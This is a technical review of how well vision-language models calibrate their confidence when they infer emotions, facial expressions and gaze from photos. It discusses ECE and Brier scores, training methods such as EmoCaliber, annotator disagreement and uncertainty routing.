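| GPT-5 | 43.15% | 28.20 | 71.4% | 81.15% | 3.39 | 84.5% |

All three models look far better calibrated on the positive/negative task than on the 25-label task. For the two Qwen models, the upper limits on mean confidence hardly differ between the tasks. If both models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was around 90% or more on each task, and their calibration improved because accuracy nearly doubled while confidence stayed about the same. GPT-5's upper limit rises by 13 points, but its accuracy rises by 38.

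Coarse labels are easier to get right because a near miss can still fall in the correct category. If the label is "amusement" and the model answers "contentment", the answer is wrong on a test with eight emotions but right on a test with only "positive" and "negative". Random guessing is also right half the time with two options, compared with 4% of the time with 25. WebEmo, one of the datasets in VECBench, sorts 25 emotions into seven groups, each either positive or negative. GPT-5 was right on 19.5% of WebEmo images with 25 labels, 44.5% with seven and 73.7% with two.

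A low ECE on a two-way test is therefore poor evidence that a model's confidence can be trusted on a more detailed question. Someone who asks what a person in a photo feels usually wants a more specific answer than whether the emotion is negative.

On the detailed labels, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL both had worse Brier scores than if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer. GPT-5 was right 43.15% of the time, so stating 43% every time would have given it a score of 0.4315 × 0.5685, or 0.245. Its actual score was 0.300, although its AUC of 0.69 means that its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.482, about twice what the same strategy would have given it.

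The results also depended on how confidence was measured. For Qwen3-VL on the detailed labels, the probability of the answer token had an ECE of 26.31 points, compared with 48.95 for the confidence the model wrote. But the token probability was nearly useless for deciding which answers to trust, with an AUC of only 0.53, while the written confidence had an AUC of 0.66.

On the positive/negative task, Qwen3-VL's token probability had an ECE of 0.37 points, the lowest in the comparison. This figure may be an error, because the Brier score for the same answers was 0.178. Always stating the model's 81.5% success rate as its confidence would have given a better score of 0.151, and a nearly perfectly calibrated model should do at least about as well as that.

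### Training a model to state its confidence

In EmoCaliber, Wu and colleagues tried to correct this overconfidence by training the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in three stages, using 143,446 images with emotion labels.

In the first stage of training, EmoCaliber learned to reason in a fixed order: pick out the most striking things in the image, describe any people, describe the surroundings, consider how these elements interact, and then name an emotion. Another AI model, Seed1.5-VL, wrote the training examples. It received each image with its correct label and wrote reasoning that led to that label. GPT-5 screened the results for invented details, faulty logic and signs that Seed1.5-VL had been given the label. This stage raised accuracy on the detailed labels from 40.73% to 54.47%, which is nearly all of EmoCaliber's gain in accuracy.

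**Confidence targets.** Next, the model answered questions about new images, and the researchers added a confidence to each answer for it to imitate. They wanted a near miss to receive more confidence than a wild one. To measure how far apart two emotions are, they used a lexicon that rates words by how pleasant, how aroused and how dominant the feeling is, and arranged the emotions in a loop according to these ratings. The distance d between two emotions is the share of the loop that separates them, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. With p as the average probability of the tokens in the reply, the target confidence was

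- 0.5 × (1 + p) if the answer was right
- 0.5 − d × p if the answer was wrong.

With p = 0.9, a right answer gets a target of 0.95. A wrong answer close to the label, with d = 0.1, gets 0.41, and one on the opposite side of the loop gets 0.05.

This scheme gives partial credit, which strict calibration doesn't, so its target mixes the chance of being correct with a judgment about how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the model is right on 60% of a group of similar images and all its errors are near misses with d = 0.1. The average target is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.41, or 0.73, so a model that learned this average would be overconfident by 13 points. If the errors were all on the opposite side of the loop, the average would be 0.59, almost equal to the model's accuracy.

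**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage, the model tried answers and received rewards. A correct answer earned 1 point, and proper formatting earned another. The reward for confidence c was log(c) if the answer was right and log(1 − c) if it was wrong. Neither logarithm can be positive, so this part is a penalty. The table shows the penalty, calculated with natural logarithms, and its average for a model that is right 60% of the time.

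| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if 60% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |

Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.10 to the reward for a right answer and subtracts 2.30 from the reward for a wrong one. A wrong answer at full confidence has an infinite penalty. If the stated confidence is c and the chance of being right is q, the average reward is q × log(c) + (1 − q) × log(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c is q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = q, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

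Wu and colleagues first tried a reward based on the Brier score, which has the same optimum, but the model's confidence clustered above 0.9. They attribute part of this failure to the learning algorithm, which has the model write several replies to the same image and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, the algorithm also divides each reply's advantage over that average by the spread of the group's scores, which can erase the difference between a serious error and a trivial one.

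Two correct replies with confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 have confidence rewards of −0.11 and −0.05, so each lies about 0.03 from their average. One right and one wrong reply, both at 0.90, have rewards of −0.11 and −2.30, so each lies about 1.10 from their average. Dividing these distances by each pair's spread gives the better reply an advantage of exactly 1 in both cases. Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 on an easy image therefore counts as much as avoiding a confident mistake, and the model's confidence drifts upward.

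Training worked only when the researchers both removed this division and used the logarithmic reward. With both changes, the Brier score on the detailed labels fell from 0.239 before the last stage to 0.228 after it. With only one change or neither, it rose to between 0.43 and 0.45. The researchers call the process unstable, so the result would need to be checked again if the process were repeated on other images.

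EmoCaliber's final accuracy on the detailed labels was 55.03%, and its ECE was 13.63 points, about half of GPT-5's. The paper's text gives the accuracy as 53.70, but its table lists that figure as the F1 score, which weights all emotions equally. Most of the calibration came from imitating the confidence targets, since the ECE was already 14.67 points before reinforcement learning.

The gain was mainly in the level of confidence. EmoCaliber separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as GPT-5 did, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.69. On positive/negative labels, GPT-5 was better by both measures, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.66. On three collections that EmoCaliber hadn't trained on, its ECE was 12.17 points against GPT-5's 19.35, and both models were about 50% accurate.

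### Confidence about the person in the picture

Most of VECBench's labels record the emotion an image evokes in viewers, and some of its images show no people, so these results don't show how well a model is calibrated about what the person in a photo feels. EmoCaliber's "60%" is an estimate of the chance that viewers gave the image a certain label.

There is less evidence on calibration for the emotion of the person shown. *UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some, and has the same lead researcher as EmoCaliber. Its facial expression tests use 500 items from each of four datasets, three of still images and one of video clips. One of the image datasets is FER+, a set of faces with crowd-sourced labels. The model picks one of seven or eight expressions by letter, without reasoning first, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that letter.

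| Model | Type | Accuracy on facial expressions | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | general | 38.2% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | general | 49.8% | 30.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | general | 54.3% | 27.8 |
| AffectGPT | trained for emotion | 15.2% | 52.9 |
| OneEmo | trained for emotion | 56.2% | 11.4 |
| UEmo-D1 | trained for emotion | 66.8% | 3.9 |

The general models were off by 22 to 30 points on faces, so the poor calibration on VECBench isn't limited to evoked emotion. AffectGPT shows that training on emotions doesn't by itself make a model well calibrated.

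UEmo-D1 is a small model that only chooses among given options. Its makers trained it on 977,270 examples, including other items from the same four face datasets. When they left out all the facial-expression data, its accuracy on faces fell from 66.8% to 30.2%. Its ECE of 3.9 points is therefore evidence of its calibration on familiar kinds of images with familiar labels. It doesn't show that the model would stay calibrated on office photos, where angry people may be much rarer.

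The length and method of training also affected UEmo-D1's calibration. With two extra passes through the training data, its average ECE across all emotion tasks tripled from 4.7 to 14.2 points, while accuracy fell by one point. Reinforcement learning with the standard algorithm nearly doubled the ECE, to 9.3 points, and left accuracy almost unchanged. This agrees with what happened during EmoCaliber's training.

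The paper reports accuracy but not calibration for commercial models on faces. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-VL-Plus all scored between 51.5% and 56.0%. A user who assumes a current commercial model reads expressions correctly nine times out of ten would be far too trusting, at least by the labels in these datasets. Neither this test set nor VECBench includes EMOTIC.

Accuracy varies widely with the images. According to *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), some models exceed 70% on FER+ and another relatively easy dataset, but the best reach only about 50% on two harder ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored below 25% overall, mostly because they answered "neutral" when a face was blurry. That answer implies that the face shows no emotion, when in fact the model couldn't make out the face. A low stated confidence would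 at least distinguish an unreadable face from an unemotional one.

Accuracy also varies by emotion. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on photos of people in context. The model was about 90% accurate for happiness, which the paper attributes mainly to smiles and expressive posture, but it often misclassified disgust. A model that assigned 70% confidence to every label could therefore have a low expected calibration error (ECE) overall while being underconfident about happiness and badly overconfident about disgust.

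Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, show how much information a written answer can leave out. They reused EmoNet-Face-HQ, a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits for which four psychology experts rated the intensity of 40 emotions. Earlier evaluators had asked models to write out their ratings and concluded that the models did hardly better than chance on average. One of the prompts in that evaluation required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to make up the other 22.

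The researchers instead asked a separate yes/no question about each emotion and read the probability of "yes". On the five emotions that experts agree about most, the average agreement between eleven open models and an individual expert rose from 0.425 to 0.553, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time and the rest from using the probability.

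These are measures of agreement, and the probabilities themselves were far from calibrated. For one portrait, a model gave "elation" a probability of 1.1%, although three of the four experts had rated it as present. But 1.1% was higher than the model's figure for elation on 84% of the portraits, so its rank was useful even though the probability was misleading. Hallmen and colleagues converted the ranks to the experts' scale using other portraits that experts had already rated. Without this conversion, the average gain shrank from 0.128 to 0.021.

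The gain was also small on 2,052 real photographs of people posing one of six expressions. Reading probabilities raised average accuracy by three percentage points, and two of the eleven models did worse.

### Separating what a model sees from what it concludes

A single confidence score doesn't show whether the doubt is about the man's brows being lowered or about lowered brows meaning anger. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to give separate confidence scores for its description of the image and its reasoning. They combine the two with the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which stays close to the lower score. If the model gives 95% to "his brows are lowered" and 30% to "that means he is angry", the combined confidence is 46%, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary average.

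The model's confidence in its description is hard to train because nobody has labelled every description as right or wrong. Instead, the researchers score each description using two measurements. They hide 80% of the image and check how much the model's word probabilities change, on the theory that they should change if the description depends on the image. They also measure how strongly the model favours one word over the alternatives as it writes. A description scores well if both measurements are high. Training then rewards the model for matching its confidence in the description to this score, and its combined confidence to whether the final answer is correct.

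On thirteen benchmarks, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model fell from 42.1 to 9.8 points. Part of the drop came from higher accuracy, which rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. When the model gave separate confidences but had no special training signal for the visual one, its ECE was 16.4 points, barely lower than the 16.7 points for a comparable method with a single confidence.

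In one test especially relevant to photographs, the researchers took mathematics problems that depend on a picture and removed the picture. The original model still stated an average confidence of about 70%. After training, its confidence was 22% without the picture and 83% with it.

Xiao and colleagues tested questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, which have correct answers. The split would suit questions about emotion well, because it matches the difference between what a person shows and what they feel. But training the combined confidence requires correct answers, and for emotions these would again be observers' labels.

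### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the confidence stated by the models it examined, including the model from *VL-Calibration*, largely does not reflect the reasons given before it. Someone who reads "lowered brows, tense jaw, so probably angry, 62%" will naturally assume that the 62% does reflect those reasons. The paper used three kinds of test, mostly on mathematics problems.

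The researchers replaced part of a model's written reasoning with a different version and measured how much its confidence changed. When they replaced the description of the image, Qwen3-VL without calibration training gave nearly the same spread of confidence values in about 40% of cases. With calibration training, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, so the training had made its confidence less sensitive to what it had written about the image.

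They then hid the reasoning from the model when it stated its confidence. Hiding a quarter, half or three quarters of the reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again.

Finally, they looked for phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original model's replies and 57.2% of the trained model's. Stated confidence showed no systematic drop after these phrases in either model, although it should drop if it follows the model's own signs of doubt.

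The researchers score how much a model's confidence depends on its reasoning by subtracting its average confidence with the reasoning hidden from its average confidence with the reasoning visible. On a scale from −1 to 1, calibration training moved the smaller model's score from 0.043 to −0.012 and a larger model's from 0.079 to −0.018. The training slightly weakened an already weak link between confidence and reasoning, even though it greatly reduced the ECE, from 43.2 to 11.6 points for the smaller model and from 40.2 to 8.1 points for the larger one.

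The stated confidence is still informative. After training, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before, with an AUC of about 0.76 compared with 0.54 and 0.56. The models could still see the image and the question while their reasoning was hidden, so their confidence may reflect how hard the question looks. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could reach a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty, without checking whether it had perceived a particular image correctly.

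They didn't test EmoCaliber, but its published results allow a rough check. Its accuracy on the four tests with detailed labels was 69.7%, 54.0%, 28.3% and 68.1%. If it had given the matching figure as its confidence for every image in each test, its Brier score would have been 0.220, where lower is better. EmoCaliber, which writes out five steps of reasoning about each image, scored 0.228. By this measure, its confidence was no better than a fixed number for each test, though the comparison is a little unfair because EmoCaliber didn't have its test results in advance.

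EmoCaliber might look better on AUC, depending on how Wu and colleagues calculated it. If they averaged the AUCs from the four tests, the fixed numbers would score 0.50, and EmoCaliber's 0.71 would show that its confidence responds to individual images. If they pooled all the answers, the fixed numbers would already score 0.67, because they separate easy tests from hard ones. In that case, EmoCaliber's confidence mostly reflects the kind of question it was answering, so someone with a single photo and a single question would learn little from it.

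## When human judges disagree about a face

To compute an expected calibration error (ECE), researchers need one correct label for each image. If ten people label a face and six choose "angry", researchers usually record "angry" and discard the other four votes. A model that answers "angry, 95%" is then scored as correct, even though four of the ten people chose another label. Wu and colleagues scored EmoCaliber against single labels of this kind.

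### What a majority label hides

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, illustrate the problem with two sets of ten votes. In one, all ten annotators choose the same emotion. In the other, six choose it and the remaining four split evenly between two others. The majority label is the same, but a careful answer would express much more doubt about the second face.

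Researchers often measure human disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the votes spread out. If there are K possible labels and p is the share of votes for a label, the normalized entropy is

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ p log p, summed over the labels that received votes.

Dividing by log K keeps the result between 0 and 1, where 1 means the votes are spread evenly over all K labels. With a 10–0–0 split, the only nonzero share is 1, and log 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. With a 6–2–2 split, the sum is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 2 × (0.2 × log 0.2), or −0.95 in natural logarithms. With seven possible emotions, log K is 1.95, so the entropy is 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49.

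Entropy does not depend on which emotions received the votes. Six votes for anger, two for disgust and two for sadness give 0.49. Six for anger, two for happiness and two for surprise give the same value, although the judges in the second group disagree about whether the emotion is negative.

Disagreement about faces is common. For *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), students acted out 40 emojis on camera, and the researchers transferred the students' movements to synthetic faces. About 30 other students judged each of the 2,111 videos. Their agreement on the best-fitting label was only 0.305 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance. The judges were mostly women aged about 20 from one university, so a more varied group might agree even less.

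Experts disagree too. Hallmen and colleagues report that agreement between two psychology experts who rated computer-generated portraits averaged 0.20 on a similar scale, across 40 emotions. One expert gave a portrait the maximum score of 7 for relief, while two others saw no relief in it. Some of this disagreement arises because many of the 40 emotions are close in meaning.

For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge whether a photo of an everyday scene supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.8 when they split three to two. The photos weren't specifically of faces, but the result suggests that an observer can be quite sure of an interpretation that many others reject.

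### Ambiguous faces and ignorant models

Inoshita and Ueno (2026) apply the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to faces in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the expression and shows up as disagreement among annotators. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned and should rise when an image is unlike those in its training data.

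More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model of the annotators could predict only that they split 6–2–2 on a certain kind of face. Asking more annotators would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't remove it.

Different evidence about the same person might resolve the ambiguity, such as a wider shot showing what the man with the laptop is working on. But extra evidence doesn't always reduce disagreement. In a study by Riedler and colleagues, participants judged each statement twice, first from a caption and then from the photo it described. Disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 statements and rose for 85. The researchers had picked statements that earlier annotators thought couldn't be decided from the caption, so these figures may not apply to easier cases.

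A single confidence score mixes two kinds of uncertainty. "Angry, 50%" could mean that about half of all viewers would see anger, which is useful information about the face. It could also mean that the model's training images included no faces photographed from this angle, which is a reason to ignore the answer.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight image classifiers on 3,572 faces from FER+, which has eight expression labels and up to ten votes per face. These are small models that can only choose a label, not vision-language models. They were trained on the majority labels, then tested to see whether the models disagreed on the same faces as the annotators.

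| | All eight models agreed | Models divided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators unanimous | 815 (22.8%) | 186 (5.2%) | 1,001 (28.0%) |
| Annotators divided | 1,195 (33.5%) | 1,376 (38.5%) | 2,571 (72.0%) |
| Total | 2,010 (56.3%) | 1,562 (43.7%) | 3,572 |

The eight models were unanimous twice as often as the human annotators. On a third of the faces, all the models agreed but the annotators didn't. In 1,092 of those 1,195 cases, the models chose the annotators' majority label, so an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal a problem.

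Agreement among the models was still some evidence of agreement among people. The annotators were unanimous 41% of the time when the models agreed, compared with 12% when the models disagreed. The 33.5% figure also somewhat overstates the mismatch, because a single dissenting vote counts as division. If ten annotators each independently had a 95% chance of choosing the obvious label, all ten would choose it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

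Comparing degrees of uncertainty avoids this problem. The rank correlation between a single model's entropy and the annotators' entropy ranged from 0.42 to 0.55, where 1 would mean that both ranked the faces identically by uncertainty. Averaging the entropies of all eight models raised the correlation only to 0.57. The single-model correlations were lower on photos of animals and vehicles, at 0.24 to 0.35.

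A strict confidence threshold didn't remove the disputed faces either. About half of the faces had an average model confidence above 95%. The entropy of annotators' labels for these faces averaged 0.156, compared with 0.247 for the whole test set. With eight possible labels, an entropy of 0.156 corresponds to nine annotators choosing one label and a tenth choosing another.

Singh and Pakrashi consider this the expected result of training on majority labels, which don't record disagreement. Vision-language models learn from much more varied material, so they might do better, but the evidence so far is mixed.

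Azari and colleagues tested several vision-language models on *Chehre*'s moving synthetic faces, including GPT-5.6 Terra, with its reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model rated each video 25 times, scoring how well every candidate label fitted. The researchers counted a person's ratings as covered if at least one of the model's 25 answers was as close to them as the ratings of the fifth-nearest other judge. A model whose answers varied as people's do should cover more than 95% of the judges' ratings.

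On the 300 most ambiguous videos, GPT-5.6 Terra covered 40% of people's ratings and Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 56%. Qwen2.5-Omni, a much smaller open model, covered 76%, although across the full dataset it was worse than both at choosing the label people rated highest. The spread of a model's answers can therefore be fairly realistic even when its best guess is often wrong.

The researchers also had the models answer as 25 different characters, ranging from friendly to unfriendly and from submissive to dominant. This raised coverage to 56% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it to 58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. A user who asks once sees only a single answer, which covered less than 30% for all three models.

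Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open vision-language models on their photos of everyday scenes and found that the models' uncertainty only weakly tracked people's.

Evidence from text alone supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The entropy of a model's answers correlated with the entropy of human annotators' answers at between 0.20 and 0.24. A small model trained on similar comments reached 0.47, so noisy human labels don't fully explain the low figures.

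The paper's title describes the labels a little too favorably. The language models matched people well on gratitude and love, which writers tend to name outright, but poorly on approval and realization, which readers have to infer. Inferring a feeling from a face may be more like inferring approval or realization from text, though the study can't show this.

### Why ordinary calibration scores mislead

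Even a model that perfectly reproduced human disagreement would get a poor ECE against majority labels. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* with an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that outputs people's vote shares as its probabilities.

Suppose each of 100 faces gets six votes for "angry" and two for each of two other labels. The oracle labels every face "angry" with 60% confidence. This matches the majority label every time, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 40 points, the gap between its accuracy and its confidence. A second model labels 95 faces "angry" and gives the other five one of the minority labels, with 95% confidence each time. The table shows how both models score against the majority label and against the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

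| Model | Stated confidence | Agrees with majority label | Gap | Agrees with random annotator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 60% | 100% | 40 points | 60% | 0 points |
| Second model | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 58% | 37 points |

Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) gives a better score to the one of these two models whose predictions don't reflect the disagreement among judges. That ranking is wrong for anyone who wants to know how people would react to the face.

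Baan and colleagues found the same effect in real votes. They used about 1,500 sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had been nearly split. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The oracle had an ECE of 25 points, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier with 74% accuracy, had an ECE of 14.

One proposal is to compare the model's probabilities with the shares of human votes separately for each item. The strictest of the proposed measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If people vote 60/20/20 and a model gives 90/5/5, the distance is (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30. A model that matches the vote shares exactly always scores 0. Another measure compares entropies, but on its own it would miss the error of a model that is 60% sure of happiness when 60% of people see anger.

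Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, divides a model's internal scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Whether it seemed to work depended on the measure. It cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 14 points to 3, but the average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, because both the worst errors and the near-perfect matches became rarer.

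Comparing distributions requires many annotators per image. If 60% of all viewers would call a face angry, the share in a sample of ten is typically off by about 15 percentage points. EMOTIC usually has three annotators per test image, which is far too few. The comparison also requires a probability for every label. If a vision-language model outputs only "angry, 60%", there is no way to tell how the other 40% is divided among the other labels.

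Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, avoid both problems by keeping the ECE and changing what counts as correct. They draw one annotator's label at random for each item, compute the ECE, and average the result over 100 rounds. A confidence of 60% is then calibrated if a randomly chosen annotator would agree 60% of the time, as in the last two columns of the table.

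In a simulation with one ambiguous group of items, temperature scaling, the usual correction, reduced the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.3 to 1.1 points. But it made the model more overconfident about what people would say, raising the ECE against random annotators from 6.3 to 9.6. Tao and colleagues also found that one randomly chosen vote per item corrected a model's confidence as well as the full set of votes did. Their tests covered small photos of objects, pairs of sentences and skin lesions, but not faces.

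This version of the ECE is the more practical test for a vision-language model, but like the ordinary ECE, it needs to be used with another measure, such as the Brier score. Only the item-by-item comparison can show whether a model's output reflects people's disagreement about a particular face.

### Training on the votes

Wang and colleagues tested four publicly available models on moving faces from DFEW, a collection of about 16,000 film clips, each with ten votes across seven emotion labels. The models were well calibrated on clips where annotators agreed, but their overconfidence grew with disagreement. On the most disputed clips, the expected calibration error (ECE) reached 28 points.

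Wang and colleagues used the ordinary ECE, but Baan and colleagues' objection to that measure doesn't explain why the models were overconfident. If a model's confidence matched the split in human votes, scoring it against majority labels would make it look underconfident on disputed clips, not overconfident.

Their remedy is to train a model on the vote counts. The model assigns each emotion a positive number α. Dividing each α by their sum, S, gives the predicted vote shares. S itself expresses how closely the model expects the votes to follow those shares. Training then favours values of α that make the actual votes probable. For N votes, with n votes for each emotion, this probability is

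P(votes) = N! × Γ(S) / Γ(N + S) × Π [Γ(n + α) / (n! × Γ(α))],

where Π multiplies the bracket over all emotions and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

A simpler method would only match the predicted shares to the observed ones. The following example shows what that leaves out, using three emotions for brevity. Both predictions have shares of 10%, 20% and 70%.

| Values of α | S | Probability of votes 1–2–7 | Probability of votes 7–2–1 |
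|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | 10 | 5.6% | 0.023% |
| 10, 20, 70 | 100 | 10.8% | 0.0004% |

If the votes are 1–2–7, the simpler method gives both predictions a perfect score, while the count-based method scores the second higher because it was right and more definite. If the votes are 7–2–1 instead, the second prediction scores far worse. The model therefore learns to use a high S only for the kinds of clips where its predicted shares are reliable.

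With this method, the ECE over all clips was 3.6 points, compared with 9 to 16 for the four public models. The same system trained only on vote shares had an ECE of 5.2 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on modelling the counts. On the most disputed clips, the new model's ECE was 7 points. Its accuracy was 71.8%, while the best public model reached 76.0%.

The system can also estimate how much people would disagree about a new clip. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with the actual entropy of the votes, so they are useful for sorting many clips but not dependable for any single one. A low S can also result from a blurry clip or the small number of votes, so it isn't a pure measure of ambiguity.

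### Reporting ambiguity and rejecting unfamiliar images

A model that can tell when a face is ambiguous could decline to answer. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor rule by itself. When their system answered only the 80% of clips with the lowest predicted disagreement, 22.2% of its answers were wrong. Selecting clips by ordinary confidence gave an error rate of 21.5%, and combining predicted disagreement with signs of missing evidence, poor image quality and unstable predictions gave 19.4%. When a clip reliably divides people, a model can still give a good answer by describing how their judgments divide.

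Inoshita and Ueno designed a routing method around this idea. They trained five copies of an image model on FER+ faces and measured total uncertainty as the entropy of the five models' averaged prediction. The average entropy of the individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part.

Two models that choose between "angry" and "happy" can average 50/50 in different ways. If both give each label 50%, their predictions match, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric because it is attributed to the ambiguity of the face. If one gives "angry" 100% and the other gives "happy" 100%, each prediction is certain, so all of the uncertainty comes from the difference between them and counts as epistemic.

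The method rejects an image if its epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold and sends it to a person for review. If the image passes but its aleatoric uncertainty is high, the method "defers" by reporting the face together with its ambiguity. It gives a plain label only when both uncertainties are low.

Annotators' disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 with the epistemic estimate, so the two estimates are far from separate. To test rejection, the researchers mixed clean faces with noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged ones. With thresholds that rejected 70% of the damaged images, the method kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces, compared with 9.8% for a single model's confidence. The method still rejected more than four-fifths of these ambiguous faces, which it was supposed to keep.

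The epistemic score also barely changed on faces from another dataset, RAF-DB, where accuracy was about 71%, compared with 86% on FER+. Inoshita and Ueno regard this as desirable because the new faces were only mildly different. For a user it is a weakness, because the score gave almost no warning that the model was wrong about twice as often.

The researchers found that when the only goal is to reduce errors, a single model's confidence works slightly better than their method and takes a fifth of the computation. Their method is worthwhile when ambiguous faces and unfamiliar images need different treatment. It would be difficult to apply to a commercial vision-language model, because users can't train several copies. Asking one model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but not what a differently trained model would answer.

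### What agreement among observers can't show

Comparing distributions still tests only whether a model agrees with observers. If all ten annotators called the man with the laptop angry, a model that answered "angry, 100%" would be calibrated by Baan and colleagues' standard, but he could have been concentrating.

Hallmen and colleagues' portraits are an extreme case because a computer generated them, so nobody in them felt anything. The experts' agreement was low but clearly above chance, and it was moderate on amusement and anger. That agreement can only be about how the faces look.

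Adding judges makes a panel better at predicting other judges. On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, the average of three experts had an agreement of 0.563 with the fourth, compared with 0.468 for a single expert. A larger panel may not be any better at judging what the person in the photograph felt.

El-Tawil and colleagues used recorded monologues to compare speakers' ratings of their own feelings with observers' ratings of short segments, and then with the average of those observer ratings over the whole monologue. Averaging raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.35 on how positive or negative the speaker felt. On how calm or excited the speaker felt, there was no agreement before averaging (−0.04) or after it (−0.18).

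## Inferring attention and intention

Where someone is looking is easier to check than what they feel. A researcher can photograph an actor who was told to look at a cup, and so know the correct answer without collecting anyone's impressions. If a vision-language model answers "he is looking at the cup, 80%", the researcher can score that confidence against a fact. Most claims about what a person finds interesting, intends or thinks can't be checked this way.

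### Heads and eyes

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, took 1,360 photos of a man at a table with two to four objects, looking at one of them. Each model had to pick that object from a list, 16 times per photo with differently worded questions. In some photos the man held his head however he liked. In others he turned it towards the object he was looking at, or kept it pointed at one object while looking at another.

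The table shows accuracy when he held his head naturally. The human figures come from a separate pilot set of 900 photos that were about equally hard.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

With four objects, GPT-5.2 was only six percentage points better than guessing. Of the 111 models tried on the pilot photos, 94 did not do significantly better than chance.

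The photos with a fixed head show that the cause is the models' reliance on head direction. When the head and eyes pointed at different objects and there were more than two to choose from, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the object in front of the head more often than the one the man was looking at. Their answers didn't measurably follow his eyes. GPT-4o responded somewhat to the eyes but still relied mainly on the head.

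Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. People did well with the same low-resolution images, and GPT-5.2 didn't improve with sharper ones. Telling the models how to solve the task made almost no difference. The researchers suspect the training data, because few internet photos clearly show eyes pointing away from the direction of the head. As a partial test, they gave Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model that isn't a vision-language model, extra training on more suitable data. Its accuracy on photos where the head and eyes point in different directions rose from 16% to 34%, so it still got most of them wrong.

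The study measured only accuracy. The models were told that they couldn't refuse and should make their best guess, and they weren't asked how confident they were. The kind of error still matters for calibration, because a model that judges gaze by the head instead of the eyes will tend to repeat the same wrong answer, so asking it again won't reveal the mistake. It could also be well calibrated when people face what they're looking at and badly overconfident when they glance sideways. Nobody knows how common such glances are in ordinary photos, and the main study used only one actor, so the size of the problem outside the laboratory is uncertain.

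### Gaze in everyday photos

Larger benchmarks use more varied pictures but don't control which way the head points. Gaze-LLE matched human performance on GazeFollow, a standard collection of internet photos, but got only 47% right in Zhang and colleagues' test with four objects on a table. A good score on GazeFollow is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the eyes.

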